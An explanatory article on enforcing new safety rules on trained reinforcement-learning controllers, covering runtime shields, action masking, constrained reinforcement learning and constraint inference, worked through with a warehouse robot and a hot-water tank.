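# Adding safety constraints to a trained policy: runtime shields, action masking and constrained reinforcement learning

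## Why a new rule cannot simply be written into a trained policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions, guided by a numerical score. Engineers use it to build game players and controllers for robots, vehicles and industrial plants. A controller often has to obey a rule that its training did not include. For example, a warehouse may close part of its floor to robots, or a plant operator may decide that a certain valve must stay shut while a pump runs. The controller otherwise works well, so engineers want to add the rule without rebuilding it. The main tools are runtime shields, which check or restrict the controller's actions while it runs; action masking, a form of shielding that removes forbidden actions before the controller chooses; and constrained reinforcement learning, which trains the controller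 further under a limit on violations.

### From rewards to a policy

In the standard picture, an *agent* acts on an *environment* in discrete steps. At each step, the agent feeds its current state to its *policy*, which returns an action. The environment responds with an observation, which the agent uses to update its state (Murphy 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). The policy is a function from what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each available action. In current systems it is usually a neural network, a formula with a very large number of adjustable parameters called weights.

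Researchers model the environment as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, define one by a set of states, including a starting state; a set of actions; a transition function, which gives the probabilities of the possible next states for every state and action; and a reward function, which attaches a number to each transition. The word "Markov" stands for an assumption, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states as follows: the current state and action contain all the information needed to predict the next state and reward. What the agent tries to make large is the *return*, the sum of all rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

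$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is one with the largest expected return.

To compare actions, many algorithms estimate *action values*. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$, in the definition that *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives, is the expected return from performing action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. Values at successive steps constrain each other through the Bellman equation,

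$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a') \,\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that the policy takes there. One large family of algorithms learns directly from this equation. The agent takes a step, the algorithm compares the two sides, and it nudges the estimate on the left towards the quantity on the right. After many repetitions a reward at the end of a corridor has worked its way back into the values of actions at the corridor's entrance.

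That procedure does not require the transition probabilities. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls a method *model-free* if it does not explicitly learn a model of the system and uses only trajectories sampled by interacting with it. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) notes that model-free learning scales well, from video games to robotic tasks, but needs many samples to perform well. It also produces a policy without a separate model of where each action leads, which matters when someone wants to forbid a place.

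### A robot at a junction

In an invented example, a warehouse delivery robot reaches a junction once per delivery and chooses one of three routes, which differ in speed and in how close they run to a loading area. During training, the robot could cut across a corner of the loading area without penalty, but the warehouse has since banned robots from it. Traffic pushes the robot into the loading area on one in ten deliveries by the short route, one in fifty by the wide route, and none by the long route.

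| Route | Expected return | Probability of entering the loading area | Probability that the trained policy picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Wide | 8 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Long | 5 | 0 | 0.05 |

A policy that always took the action with the highest value would choose the short route every time. The trained policy keeps some spread, as policies that output probabilities commonly do. Its expected return per delivery is

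$$0.80 \times 10 + 0.15 \times 8 + 0.05 \times 5 = 9.45$$

and its probability of violating the new rule is

$$0.80 \times 0.10 + 0.15 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.083.$$

That is about 83 violations in a thousand deliveries, from a robot that does exactly what its training rewarded.

### Why there is no entry to edit

In a conventional program, a programmer could put a condition in front of the line that selects the route, but a neural network has no such line. Every weight affects the output in many states, so changing the weights to make the short route less likely at this junction also changes what the robot does in corridors unrelated to the loading area.

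The difficulty goes deeper than the storage format. Suppose the warehouse had written the rule into the reward from the start, as a penalty of $k$ points for each entry into the loading area. Since expectations add, the value of each action under the same policy would then have been

$$Q^\pi_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q^\pi_{\text{old}}(s,a) - k\, C^\pi(s,a)$$

where $C^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of entries that follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training had no reason to estimate $C^\pi$. No signal marked an entry into the loading area as different from any other movement, so the correction term is missing from the weights, and nobody can recover it by inspecting them. An engineer could estimate it by watching the robot run and counting, but that is fresh data collection and fresh learning.

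With a penalty of 30 points, the values of the three routes fall from 10, 8 and 5 to 7, 7.4 and 5. The old estimates are therefore too high by 3, 0.6 and 0 points, and the best action changes from the short route to the wide one. Earlier decisions about whether to approach this junction are also affected, because they rely on the old expected return of 9.45, and under the penalty the same policy has an expected return of only 6.96. Through the Bellman equation, this error spreads to every state from which the robot might reach the junction, in proportion to how likely it is to do so. All of this assumes a fixed policy. Once the policy starts to choose other routes, both terms on the right-hand side change again.

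Many deployed controllers do not even contain the old values. In actor-critic algorithms, an actor selects actions and a critic estimates values to guide the actor's training. The finished robot needs only the actor. The actor's probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 result from many comparisons under the old reward, but it does not store the returns of 10, 8 and 5.

Sometimes the network also lacks an input the rule depends on. If the warehouse closes the loading area only between eight and ten in the morning, and the robot's observations do not include the time, no setting of the existing weights makes the robot behave differently at nine and at eleven. The observations were sufficient to predict the old reward, but the new reward also depends on the time.

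### What retraining costs

The most direct way to add a rule is to put a penalty for breaking it into the reward and train the policy again. This makes sense when the network is small, the simulator is accurate, the rule is permanent and the tests run automatically, but it has drawbacks in other settings.

One difficulty is getting enough data. Könighofer and colleagues observe that a model-free learner has to explore much unsafe behaviour to learn that it is unsafe. In a thousand deliveries under its present policy, the robot would enter the loading area about 80 times by the short route and about 3 times by the wide one. Three events are too few to estimate the wide route's risk reliably, since another thousand deliveries might well produce one or six. Each entry also violates the rule that the training is meant to enforce. Training in a simulator would avoid violations in the warehouse,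 but the simulator would have to reproduce the probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02, and Murphy notes that the distribution of the environment's responses is usually unknown.

A penalty also does not amount to a prohibition. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview by researchers who developed the technique, points out that penalising unsafe actions during learning does not guarantee that the agent will never choose one, even after learning, when it acts on its best current knowledge. In the example, a penalty of 20 points still leaves the short route ahead, at 8 against 7.6 for the wide route. A penalty of 30 points puts the wide route ahead, but a robot that always takes it still enters the loading area once in fifty deliveries.

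After retraining, the tests have to start over. Retraining may change the network's output in any state, including those the rule does not touch, so evidence that the old network stopped for pedestrians and docked correctly does not apply to the new one. Könighofer and colleagues add the usual caution that testing can often reveal only the presence of failures, not their absence. For a warehouse that changes its floor plan every month, the testing could easily be a bigger burden than the computing.

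### Two places to intervene

A safety constraint can act on a policy's output or on its weights. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes three approaches: engineering the reward, adding a second signal for cost, and blocking unsafe actions at run time. The first two act on the weights, and the third acts on the output.

An engineer can intervene at the output by leaving the network unchanged and placing a *shield* between it and the motors. A *pre-shield*, or action mask, gives the policy a list of the actions that are safe in the current state before it chooses. A *post-shield* checks the selected action and replaces it with a safe one if necessary. In both cases, a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment determine, usually in advance, which actions count as safe. The model supplies the information about consequences that the network lacks. Alshiekh and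 colleagues stress that their construction assumes little about the learner's inputs and outputs and almost nothing about its inner workings, so the same shield can work with a small table of values or a large network.

Using a separate component to limit a controller's choices is an older idea than deep learning. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, Ramadge and Wonham (1987) described a supervisor that steers a process by preventing certain events. They showed that deciding whether a suitable supervisor exists reduces to finding the largest set of event sequences that is both legal and enforceable. Their later survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, gives the example of a cat and a mouse in a maze of one-way doors. The supervisor controls every door but one, and it keeps the animals from ever sharing a room, preserves their way back to the start, and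 otherwise gives them as much freedom as possible. A related approach uses a backup controller. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha presents the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified one, and rejects any command that might lead to instability. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, based on the control laws of the 747, can handle. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) showed how to generate shields automatically for reactive hardware, meaning circuits that must respond to every input immediately, even after an error. Their traffic-light shield never gives two crossing roads a green light together, whatever the controller outputs. In 2017 Alshiekh and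 colleagues placed such shields in the loop between a reinforcement-learning agent and its environment.

Bloem and colleagues argue that certifying a small shield against a few critical properties is easier than certifying a complex design against them, and that a shield built without reference to the design's internals stays valid when the design changes. This reasoning applies directly to neural networks. The warehouse could replace the robot's network next year and keep the shield, provided that the robot still moves in the same way and the model still describes the floor. The protection lasts only while the shield is attached, because the network still assigns a probability of 0.80 to the short route and keeps whatever goal it learned in training, even a wrong one.

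The other option is to change the weights. In constrained reinforcement learning, the environment returns a *cost* as well as a reward, and the algorithm looks for a policy with a high return whose expected total cost stays within a limit. For the robot, the cost could be 1 for each entry into the loading area and 0 otherwise. The algorithm would then shift the probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 until the average number of entries fell low enough, typically by adjusting a penalty on each unit of cost during training. After training, the robot runs without any extra component.

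Fine-tuning the policy to follow the new rule is still training, but it starts from the existing weights rather than random ones. The robot therefore does not have to relearn how to steer or dock, and a modest change of behaviour may need far less data than the original training did. However, the algorithm needs an environment or a simulator to sample from, it learns about violations largely by committing them, and, as Könighofer and colleagues note of constrained policy optimisation, it gives no safety guarantee during learning. Fine-tuning can also disturb behaviour unrelated to the rule, and the resulting network needs a new round of tests.

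## Stating the rule: forbidden states, probability limits and cost budgets

An engineer has to state an instruction such as "keep out of the loading area" mathematically before a shield or training algorithm can use it. The instruction could mean that the robot may never enter, that it may enter only rarely, or that it may enter if it leaves quickly. The engineer's choice of meaning determines which tool can enforce the rule and what can be guaranteed. For example, 50 deliveries in a row by a route around the loading area would not prove that the robot will never enter it.

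| Form of the rule | The warehouse's rule in that form | Usual tool | Does the robot comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | The robot is never in the loading area | Shield computed for the worst case | No, because it might enter |
| Rule over time | After any entry, the robot is out again within three steps | The same kind of shield, with a memory | Only if it can always leave in time |
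| Probability limit | The chance of any entry in 50 deliveries is at most 0.05 | Probabilistic shield | No, the chance is 0.64 |
| Cost budget | The expected number of entries in 50 deliveries is at most 1 | Constrained reinforcement learning | Yes, it is exactly 1 |

### Forbidden states and the labels behind them

The simplest kind of rule is an *invariant*, a condition that must hold in every state the agent visits. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank whose level should never fall below one litre. For the robot, the engineer chooses a set $B$ of forbidden states and requires that $s_t \notin B$ at every step $t$.

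$B$ is defined using labels rather than listed state by state. A state of the robot may include its position, speed, battery charge and camera image, and a *labelling function* $f: S \to L$ maps each state to the few labels that the rule uses. Here the labels could be "inside" and "outside", and $f$ could compare the robot's estimated position with a floor map. For a rule against collisions, $f$ must identify which states count as "collision", and it may be a neural network that takes camera images as input.

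Any guarantee therefore applies only to the labels. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shield can keep an agent out of states marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. Labels can be wrong even when every sensor works. If $f$ uses only the robot's centre point, a robot 80 centimetres wide can have nearly 40 centimetres of its body in the loading area while its label is still "outside". Labelling errors also affect cost budgets. If the label misses one entry in five, a measured average of 1 entry corresponds to a true average of 1.25.

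The list of forbidden outcomes can also be too short. A rule against hitting people, shelves and other robots permits driving into a glass door, since anything not on the list is allowed. A post-shield enforcing that rule might even replace an action that would hit a shelf with one that drives the robot into the glass door. An engineer can instead list the patches of floor known to be clear and forbid the rest. That blocks some harmless places, and it helps only with harms that depend on where the robot is.

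### Rules over time

Some rules concern order and duration. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) expresses them by adding operators over a sequence of steps to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then":

- $X\,p$ ("next"): $p$ holds at the next step.
- $G\,p$ ("globally"): $p$ holds now and at every later step.
- $F\,p$ ("eventually"): $p$ holds now or at some later step.
- $p\;U\,q$ ("until"): $q$ holds now or later, and $p$ holds at every step before that.

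Alshiekh and colleagues use the logic for a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A controller opens and closes the inflow valve, and one step lasts one second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Their formula is

$$
\begin{aligned}
& G(\text{level} > 0) \\
\wedge\; & G(\text{level} < 100) \\
\wedge\; & G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big) \\
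\wedge\; & G\big((\text{close} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open})\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Read aloud, clause by clause, it runs:

1. At every second, the level is above zero.
2. And at every second, the level is below 100 litres.
3. And at every second, if the valve is open now and closed one second from now, then it is also closed two and three seconds from now.
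4. And at every second, if the valve is closed now and open one second from now, then it is also open two and three seconds from now.

The first two clauses are invariants. The other two need memory, because whether a closed valve may open depends on how long it has been closed, and neither the water level nor the valve's position contains that information. This memory can be added with a *safety automaton*, a small finite-state machine that updates its state at each step based on the current label and action, and enters an error state when the agent breaks the rule. For the valve, it has to count the seconds since the last switch, up to three. Pairing the automaton's state with the environment's state turns the timed rule into an invariant, "never enter the error state", so one algorithm can compute shields for both kinds of rule, although the model becomes larger.

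### Safety and liveness

The whole tank formula is a *safety* specification in the technical sense, meaning that every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can make satisfy the formula. For example, if the valve is open, closed, closed and open in four successive seconds, the sequence has violated the third clause by the fourth second, whatever happens later.

A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens, such as $F\,\text{delivered}$. No finite record can prove a violation, since a robot that has stood in a corridor for six hours may still deliver in the seventh. An "until" property combines safety and liveness, because it also requires $q$ to happen at some point. Safety alone does not make a robot useful, because a robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies every rule about the loading area.

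A filter that only blocks actions cannot enforce liveness in general, because there may be no step at which it should block. For example, a robot that waits forever never makes its delivery, but each second of waiting leaves delivery possible. Forbidding waiting would not guarantee delivery, because the robot could drive in circles instead. The ban could also be unsafe, because waiting is sometimes the only safe action.

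Blocking actions does help with liveness under extra assumptions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone that must not drain its battery before it reaches its destination. A shield can keep the drone out of states from which it cannot arrive, and that is enough if the drone will eventually try every remaining action, as a learner that sometimes acts at random would. A fixed policy might never try some of those actions, so a shield for liveness then has to force particular ones. It may do so too early, when the agent would have succeeded by itself.

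Adding a deadline often removes the problem. "Deliver within 30 minutes" is a safety property because 30 minutes without a delivery proves that the rule has been broken. It is probably also closer to what the warehouse operator wants.

### A limit on the probability of a violation

As an invariant, the ban on the loading area leaves the robot only the long route, the one without risk. A warehouse that finds this too slow might accept a small risk and require

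$$P\big(s_t \in B \ \text{for some}\ t \le h\big) \le \varepsilon$$

where $h$ is the horizon and $\varepsilon$ the risk threshold. The horizon has to be finite in most applications. As *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains, an event with a very small probability at every step will happen eventually, so over unlimited time the rule would be almost as strict as an outright ban. The expected life of the battery or the length of the mission are natural choices for $h$.

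A limit on each decision is a different rule from a limit on the whole mission. The wide route carries a risk of 0.02 per delivery. If the deliveries are independent, the chance of at least one entry in 50 of them is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

To keep that chance at 0.05 with equal risk on every delivery, the robot would need a risk of about 0.001 each time, roughly a twentieth of the wide route's. Alternatively, it could take the wide route twice and the long route on the other 48 deliveries, for a total risk of about 0.04. A third trip by the wide route would bring the total to 0.059.

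Probabilistic shields can have this gap. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a definition in which an action is safe if the probability of a violation within $h$ steps is at most $\varepsilon$, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible after taking it. With a threshold of 0.05 and a horizon of 50 deliveries, such a shield blocks the short route, which has a risk of 0.10. It allows the wide route, which has a risk of 0.02 now and none later if the robot then keeps to the long route. But the shield doesn't require the robot to keep to the long route. At the next junction, it repeats the calculation without counting the risk already taken and allows the wide route again. A shield working as designed can therefore allow the wide route 50 times, which raises the chance of an entry to 0.64.

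The overview acknowledges this downside with a small example of its own and considers two alternatives. The first is a shield that tracks past risk, which here would permit two trips by the wide route. The overview objects that such schemes are hard to compute and restrict the agent because of dangers it has already escaped. The second is to ban the risky action altogether, but in many environments that leaves no permitted action even where safe policies exist. It therefore matters whether a shield's threshold of 0.05 applies to each decision or to a whole mission.

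Averaging over steps loses information in a similar way. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the probability that a whole run is safe with the probability of being in a safe state, averaged over the run's steps. This average has the form of an ordinary return, so standard algorithms can maximise it. Meeting the target on average is necessary for a safe run but not sufficient. A robot that avoids the loading area with probability 0.98 on each delivery has an average of 0.98, but it completes 50 deliveries without entering the area 36 per cent of the time.

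### A budget for expected cost

The constrained MDP uses an average from the start. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, credit the framework to Altman's work of 1999. It adds two things to an ordinary MDP: a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a budget $d \ge 0$. The task is to find the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d.$$

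If costs are never negative, a budget of zero amounts to a hard constraint, since the policy may never incur a cost. A positive budget is a soft constraint, which tolerates some violations. For the robot, with a cost of 1 per entry and no discounting, 50 deliveries have an expected cost of 5 by the short route, 1 by the wide route and 0 by the long route. The trained policy's mix of routes has an expected cost of 4.15, so the policy would have to change to meet a budget of 1.

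Cost budgets suit quantities that add up over time. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, whose total energy use must stay below its battery charge until it reaches a charging station. A limit on the expected total does not guarantee this. If a trip uses 40 or 60 kilowatt-hours with equal probability, a car with a charge of 50 kilowatt-hours meets the budget on average but runs out of power on half its trips. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a stricter version, in which the total cost must stay within the limit with probability 1. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends this requirement to training.

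An expected count does not determine the chance of a violation either. One robot might enter the loading area once in every batch of 50 deliveries. Another might enter on all 50 deliveries in one of every 50 batches and never in the rest. Both average one entry per batch, but the chance that a batch contains an entry is 1 for the first robot and 0.02 for the second.

However, a budget does imply a probability limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a run of $T+1$ steps and a risk limit $\delta$. It assigns a cost of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe one, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, a run with $N$ unsafe steps has a total cost of $N - \delta$, so the expected value of $N$ must be at most $\delta$. The chance of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number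 of them, so it is also at most $\delta$. The reverse does not hold. A policy that spends 50 steps in the loading area on one run in a hundred has a violation probability of 0.01 but an expected count of 0.5.

Discounting weakens the link because later violations count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, an entry at step 200 counts as only 0.13 of an entry at step 0. The 2026 paper shows that the excess over the probability limit shrinks to zero as the discount factor approaches 1, and that a tighter cost function removes the excess but makes the policy more cautious.

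### Inferring the rule from demonstrations

People sometimes follow rules they cannot write down, such as how much distance to leave behind a lorry in the rain. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define the field's task as using demonstrations to infer the implicit constraints that experts respect. Anwar and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that can cross either of two bridges to reach its goal. The lower bridge is quicker but has a lion on it, so the expert takes the upper one. An observer who knows that speed earns reward can conclude from this choice that something is wrong with the lower bridge.

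The algorithm trains a policy to maximise the known reward under its current guess at the constraint, then adjusts a neural network to forbid what that policy does and the expert does not, and repeats. A further term keeps the forbidden set small, since otherwise the network could forbid anything the expert never did. In simulation, two walking robots learned to stay out of a forbidden region about as well as the expert. The method covers only hard constraints, and its probability model holds only for deterministic environments.

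Later tests were less encouraging. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared four methods on simulated robots and highway driving. Their own method broke the true rule in 0 to 59 per cent of test runs, depending on the task, and no method was best on every task. Performance fell further when the demonstrations contained violations. Liu and colleagues also note that different pairs of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour, so these methods usually assume that the reward is known. According to Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, most methods still need resource-intensive exploration that may break the rule during training, and few guarantee that the recovered constraint is accurate. Their own method instead generates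 the forbidden behaviour inside a learned model, but they have tested it only in simulation.

Even a perfect learner may recover the wrong constraint from safe demonstrations. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that, under idealised assumptions, constraint learning finds the states from which failure is inevitable, rather than only the failures themselves. A careful driver avoids both the tree and every position and speed from which a crash is certain, so safe demonstrations cannot separate the two sets. The set of states that lead inevitably to failure also depends on the vehicle. In experiments with a simulated car and a round obstacle, the learned constraint was larger for a sluggish car than for an agile one. Similarly, a constraint learned from a heavy forklift would keep a nimble delivery robot away from places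 where it could easily stop in time. Anwar and colleagues did transfer a learned constraint between robots, but agile robots, for which the two sets nearly coincide, are common in this literature and may hide the problem.

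## Computing which actions are safe from a model of the environment

An engineer needs a model of the environment, as well as a rule about bad states, to work out which actions a shield should forbid. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for the edge of a cliff. Braking there is too late, so the shield has to slow the car down while it is still far from the edge. Finding the last moment at which braking works requires a model of how the car moves.

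The shield gives an absolute guarantee of safety if the model lists every possible outcome without probabilities, and limits the risk if the model assigns each outcome a probability. In both cases, the computation works backwards from the unsafe states to the actions that lead to them.

### A game against the environment

An absolute guarantee requires an *abstraction*, a simplified model that includes everything the real environment might do that affects the rule. For the hot-water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues assume only that 1 to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, nothing flows in while it is closed, and 0 to 1 litre flows out per second at all times. So in one second the level can rise by up to 2 litres with the valve open and fall by up to 1 litre with it closed. The abstraction leaves out the heater, although the learner's task is to save the heater's energy. An abstraction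 can have finitely many states even if the real environment has infinitely many or engineers know it only roughly.

The algorithm pairs each state of the abstraction, such as "the level is 57 litres", with a state of the safety automaton, such as "the valve opened one second ago". For the tank, this gives 602 states, including one error state that represents every violation of the rule.

The algorithm then treats this combination as a game between the agent and the environment. In each round, the environment supplies the next label and the agent picks an action. The agent wins if the play never reaches the error state. The tank has no real opponent, but the algorithm assumes one because the guarantee must hold for every possible sequence of events, including the worst.

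### Working backwards from failure

A state is *dangerous* if the environment can force a violation from it, whatever the agent does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a simple way to find all such states. The algorithm starts with the set $D_0$ of unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state in which no action is certain to avoid the set:

$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\, s : \text{every action in } s \text{ has a possible next state in } D_k \,\}$$

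It stops at a *fixed point*, when a further round adds nothing. With finitely many states this must happen, and the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the game. The remaining states form the winning region $W$, from which the agent can stay safe for ever. The shield allows exactly the actions that stay inside it:

$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{\, a : \text{every possible next state after } a \text{ lies in } W \,\}$$

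The tank is simple enough to work through by hand, with levels in whole litres. After each switch, the valve must keep its new setting for three seconds. The first round of the algorithm finds the states in which the valve must keep its setting for one more second and the tank could overflow or empty in that time. The second round does the same for states with two seconds left.

| Seconds until the valve may switch | Dangerous levels, valve open | Dangerous levels, valve closed |
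|---|---|---|
| Any (rule already broken) | 100 litres or more | 0 litres |
| 1 | 98 litres or more | 1 litre or less |
| 2 | 96 litres or more | 2 litres or less |

A third round adds nothing because the valve is free to switch by then. At least one of its two settings is safe, since the level cannot fall while the valve is open or rise while it is closed.

The allowed actions follow from the table. If the controller opens a closed valve at 94 litres, the level could reach 96 a second later with two seconds still to go, which is dangerous. From 93 litres it could reach only 95, which is safe. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. By the same reasoning, it forbids closing the valve below 4 litres, and it forces a closed valve open when the level falls to 1 litre. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same limits of 93 and 4 litres for their computed shield.

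A shield may block an action that would cause no harm. If nobody draws hot water, a controller that closes the valve at 3 litres leaves the tank at 3 litres. The shield still blocks this action because the abstraction permits an outflow of 1 litre per second for the next three seconds.

This caution lowers the warehouse robot's expected return per delivery from 9.45 to 5. An opponent in control of the traffic would push the robot into the loading area on its first trip by the short or the wide route, so the worst-case shield allows only the long route. The shield blocks the short and wide routes alike, even though the short one is five times as risky.

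### What the guarantee covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield enforces the rule and always leaves the agent at least one action. Suppose the agent starts in the winning region. Every state there has at least one action that keeps the agent inside whatever the environment does, because the backward computation removed the states that had none. The shield permits only such actions, so the agent never leaves the region. The error state is outside the region, so the agent never breaks the rule.

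The argument holds only if the system starts in a state from which it can stay safe. A tank that starts at 99 litres, with a valve that opened a moment ago, may overflow whatever the controller does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that no shield exists when no action is safe, and that the practical remedy is to relax the requirements if possible.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove minimal interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only if it has to. If the shield blocks an action, the environment could force a violation after that action, using only behaviour that the abstraction permits. For the proof, they construct an environment that chooses uniformly at random among the next steps that the abstraction permits and is consistent with everything the agent has observed. A violation of a safety specification takes only finitely many steps, and every finite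 sequence that the abstraction permits has a positive probability in this environment. The agent would therefore run some risk of a violation after the blocked action, whatever it did next. The abstraction does not rule out that this is the real environment, so the shield has to block the action.

Minimal interference is therefore relative to the abstraction. If the real outflow from the tank never exceeded half a litre per second, closing the valve at 3 litres would be safe, because at least 1.5 litres would remain after three seconds, but the shield would still forbid it. For the shield to permit more actions, the engineer has to supply a tighter abstraction and evidence that its limits hold.

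Both proofs also assume that the environment stays within the abstraction. If a pipe bursts and drains 5 litres per second, the play leaves the model. Alshiekh and colleagues count such plays as won by the agent and merge them into a "paradise state". Otherwise, the environment could win every game by doing something the abstraction excludes, and no action would ever count as safe. But because the agent has already won in the paradise state, every action there counts as safe, and a shield built exactly this way stops blocking anything. The tank with the burst pipe could run dry with the valve closed and the shield in place. Reaching the paradise state proves that the abstraction is wrong, so an engineer can use it as an alarm.

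### From possibilities to probabilities

Treating the environment as an opponent is too strict for many uses. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of sensors that fail rarely but with serious consequences. Assuming they never fail is too optimistic, but assuming they fail whenever failure would do the most harm leaves hardly any safe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields that instead use the probabilities of what the environment will do.

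The computation finds, for every state and action, the smallest achievable probability of reaching a bad state within $h$ steps. Let $x_h(s)$ be this probability from state $s$, and let $q_h(s,a)$ be the same probability if the agent first takes action $a$. With no steps left, $x_0(s)$ is 1 if $s$ is bad and 0 otherwise. For longer horizons,

$$q_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{h-1}(s')$$

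$$x_h(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is bad} \\ \min_a q_h(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The computer fills in the values for one step, then uses them to find the values for two steps, and so on. This method is called dynamic programming, and its running time is proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. The shield then allows action $a$ in state $s$ if

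$$q_h(s,a) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the risk threshold. Because of the minimum in the second equation, $q_h(s,a)$ is the risk of taking $a$ now and behaving as safely as possible afterwards.

The same overview illustrates the difference from the worst case with a drone hovering in a grid cell beside a building while the wind blows from the south-west. If the drone flies east, it hits the building. If it flies north, it reaches the next free cell with probability $p$, and the wind pushes it into the building with probability $1-p$. The worst-case computation classifies the cell as dangerous because either action might end in a collision. With $p = 0.95$ and a horizon of one step, the probabilistic computation gives flying east a risk of 1 and flying north a risk of 0.05. Over a longer horizon, the risk of flying north also includes 0.95 times the smallest risk from the next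 cell.

At the warehouse junction, the safest way to continue after any choice is to take the long route every time, which adds no risk. The computed risk of each route is therefore its risk on a single delivery, however many deliveries the horizon covers. A threshold of 0.05 allows both the wide and long routes, so the best available return rises from 5 to 8.

A shield with a finite horizon can detect danger too late. Suppose a loaded cart needs 30 steps to stop and the shield computes risk over only the next 20. The computed risk stays at zero until the cart is 20 steps from the wall, when no action can prevent a collision. A worst-case shield would have intervened in time because its backward computation continues until the result stops changing.

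Sometimes every action exceeds the threshold. The engineer then needs a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the safest available action. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem with a relative threshold. They allow an action if

$$\delta \cdot q_h(s,a) \le \min_{a'} q_h(s,a')$$

for a chosen $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The safest action always passes this test. With $\delta = 0.5$, the shield allows any action that is at most twice as risky as the safest one. At the warehouse junction, though, the safest route has no risk, and twice zero is still zero, so the relative threshold blocks the wide route just as the worst-case shield does. If the long route had a risk of 0.01, the same threshold would allow the wide route and block the short one.

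### Small risks that add up

Such a shield limits the risk of each decision separately, so the total risk over a mission can still exceed the limit. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a chain of four decisions, in each of which the agent can take action A, which has no risk, or action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The total risk over the four decisions must not exceed 0.1, so the agent can take B only once. The overview compares three answers to whether a shield should allow B at the second decision.

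| Design of the shield | Does it allow B at the second decision? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Consider only future risk | Yes | The agent may take B four times, with a total risk of 0.34 |
| Consider past risk as well | Only if the agent took A the first time | The agent keeps to the limit, but the shield needs a memory |
| Ban B altogether | No | The agent keeps to the limit here, but in other environments no action may remain |

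The overview uses the first design because it follows the principle of the worst-case shield, which allows any action after which the agent can still keep the rule. This principle is sound in the worst-case setting, where an allowed action carries no risk, but in the probabilistic setting an allowed action may use up part of the acceptable risk. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of shield and states that it ignores past risk to keep the computation tractable.

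A better design cannot remove the problem entirely. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can both enforce a limit on total risk and leave alone every policy that already meets the limit. The example in the proof amounts to a coin toss that sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a fatal action and a harmless one. The total risk must not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room, whichever room it is, meets the limit because the agent enters each room half the time, but a policy that takes it in both rooms is certain to fail.

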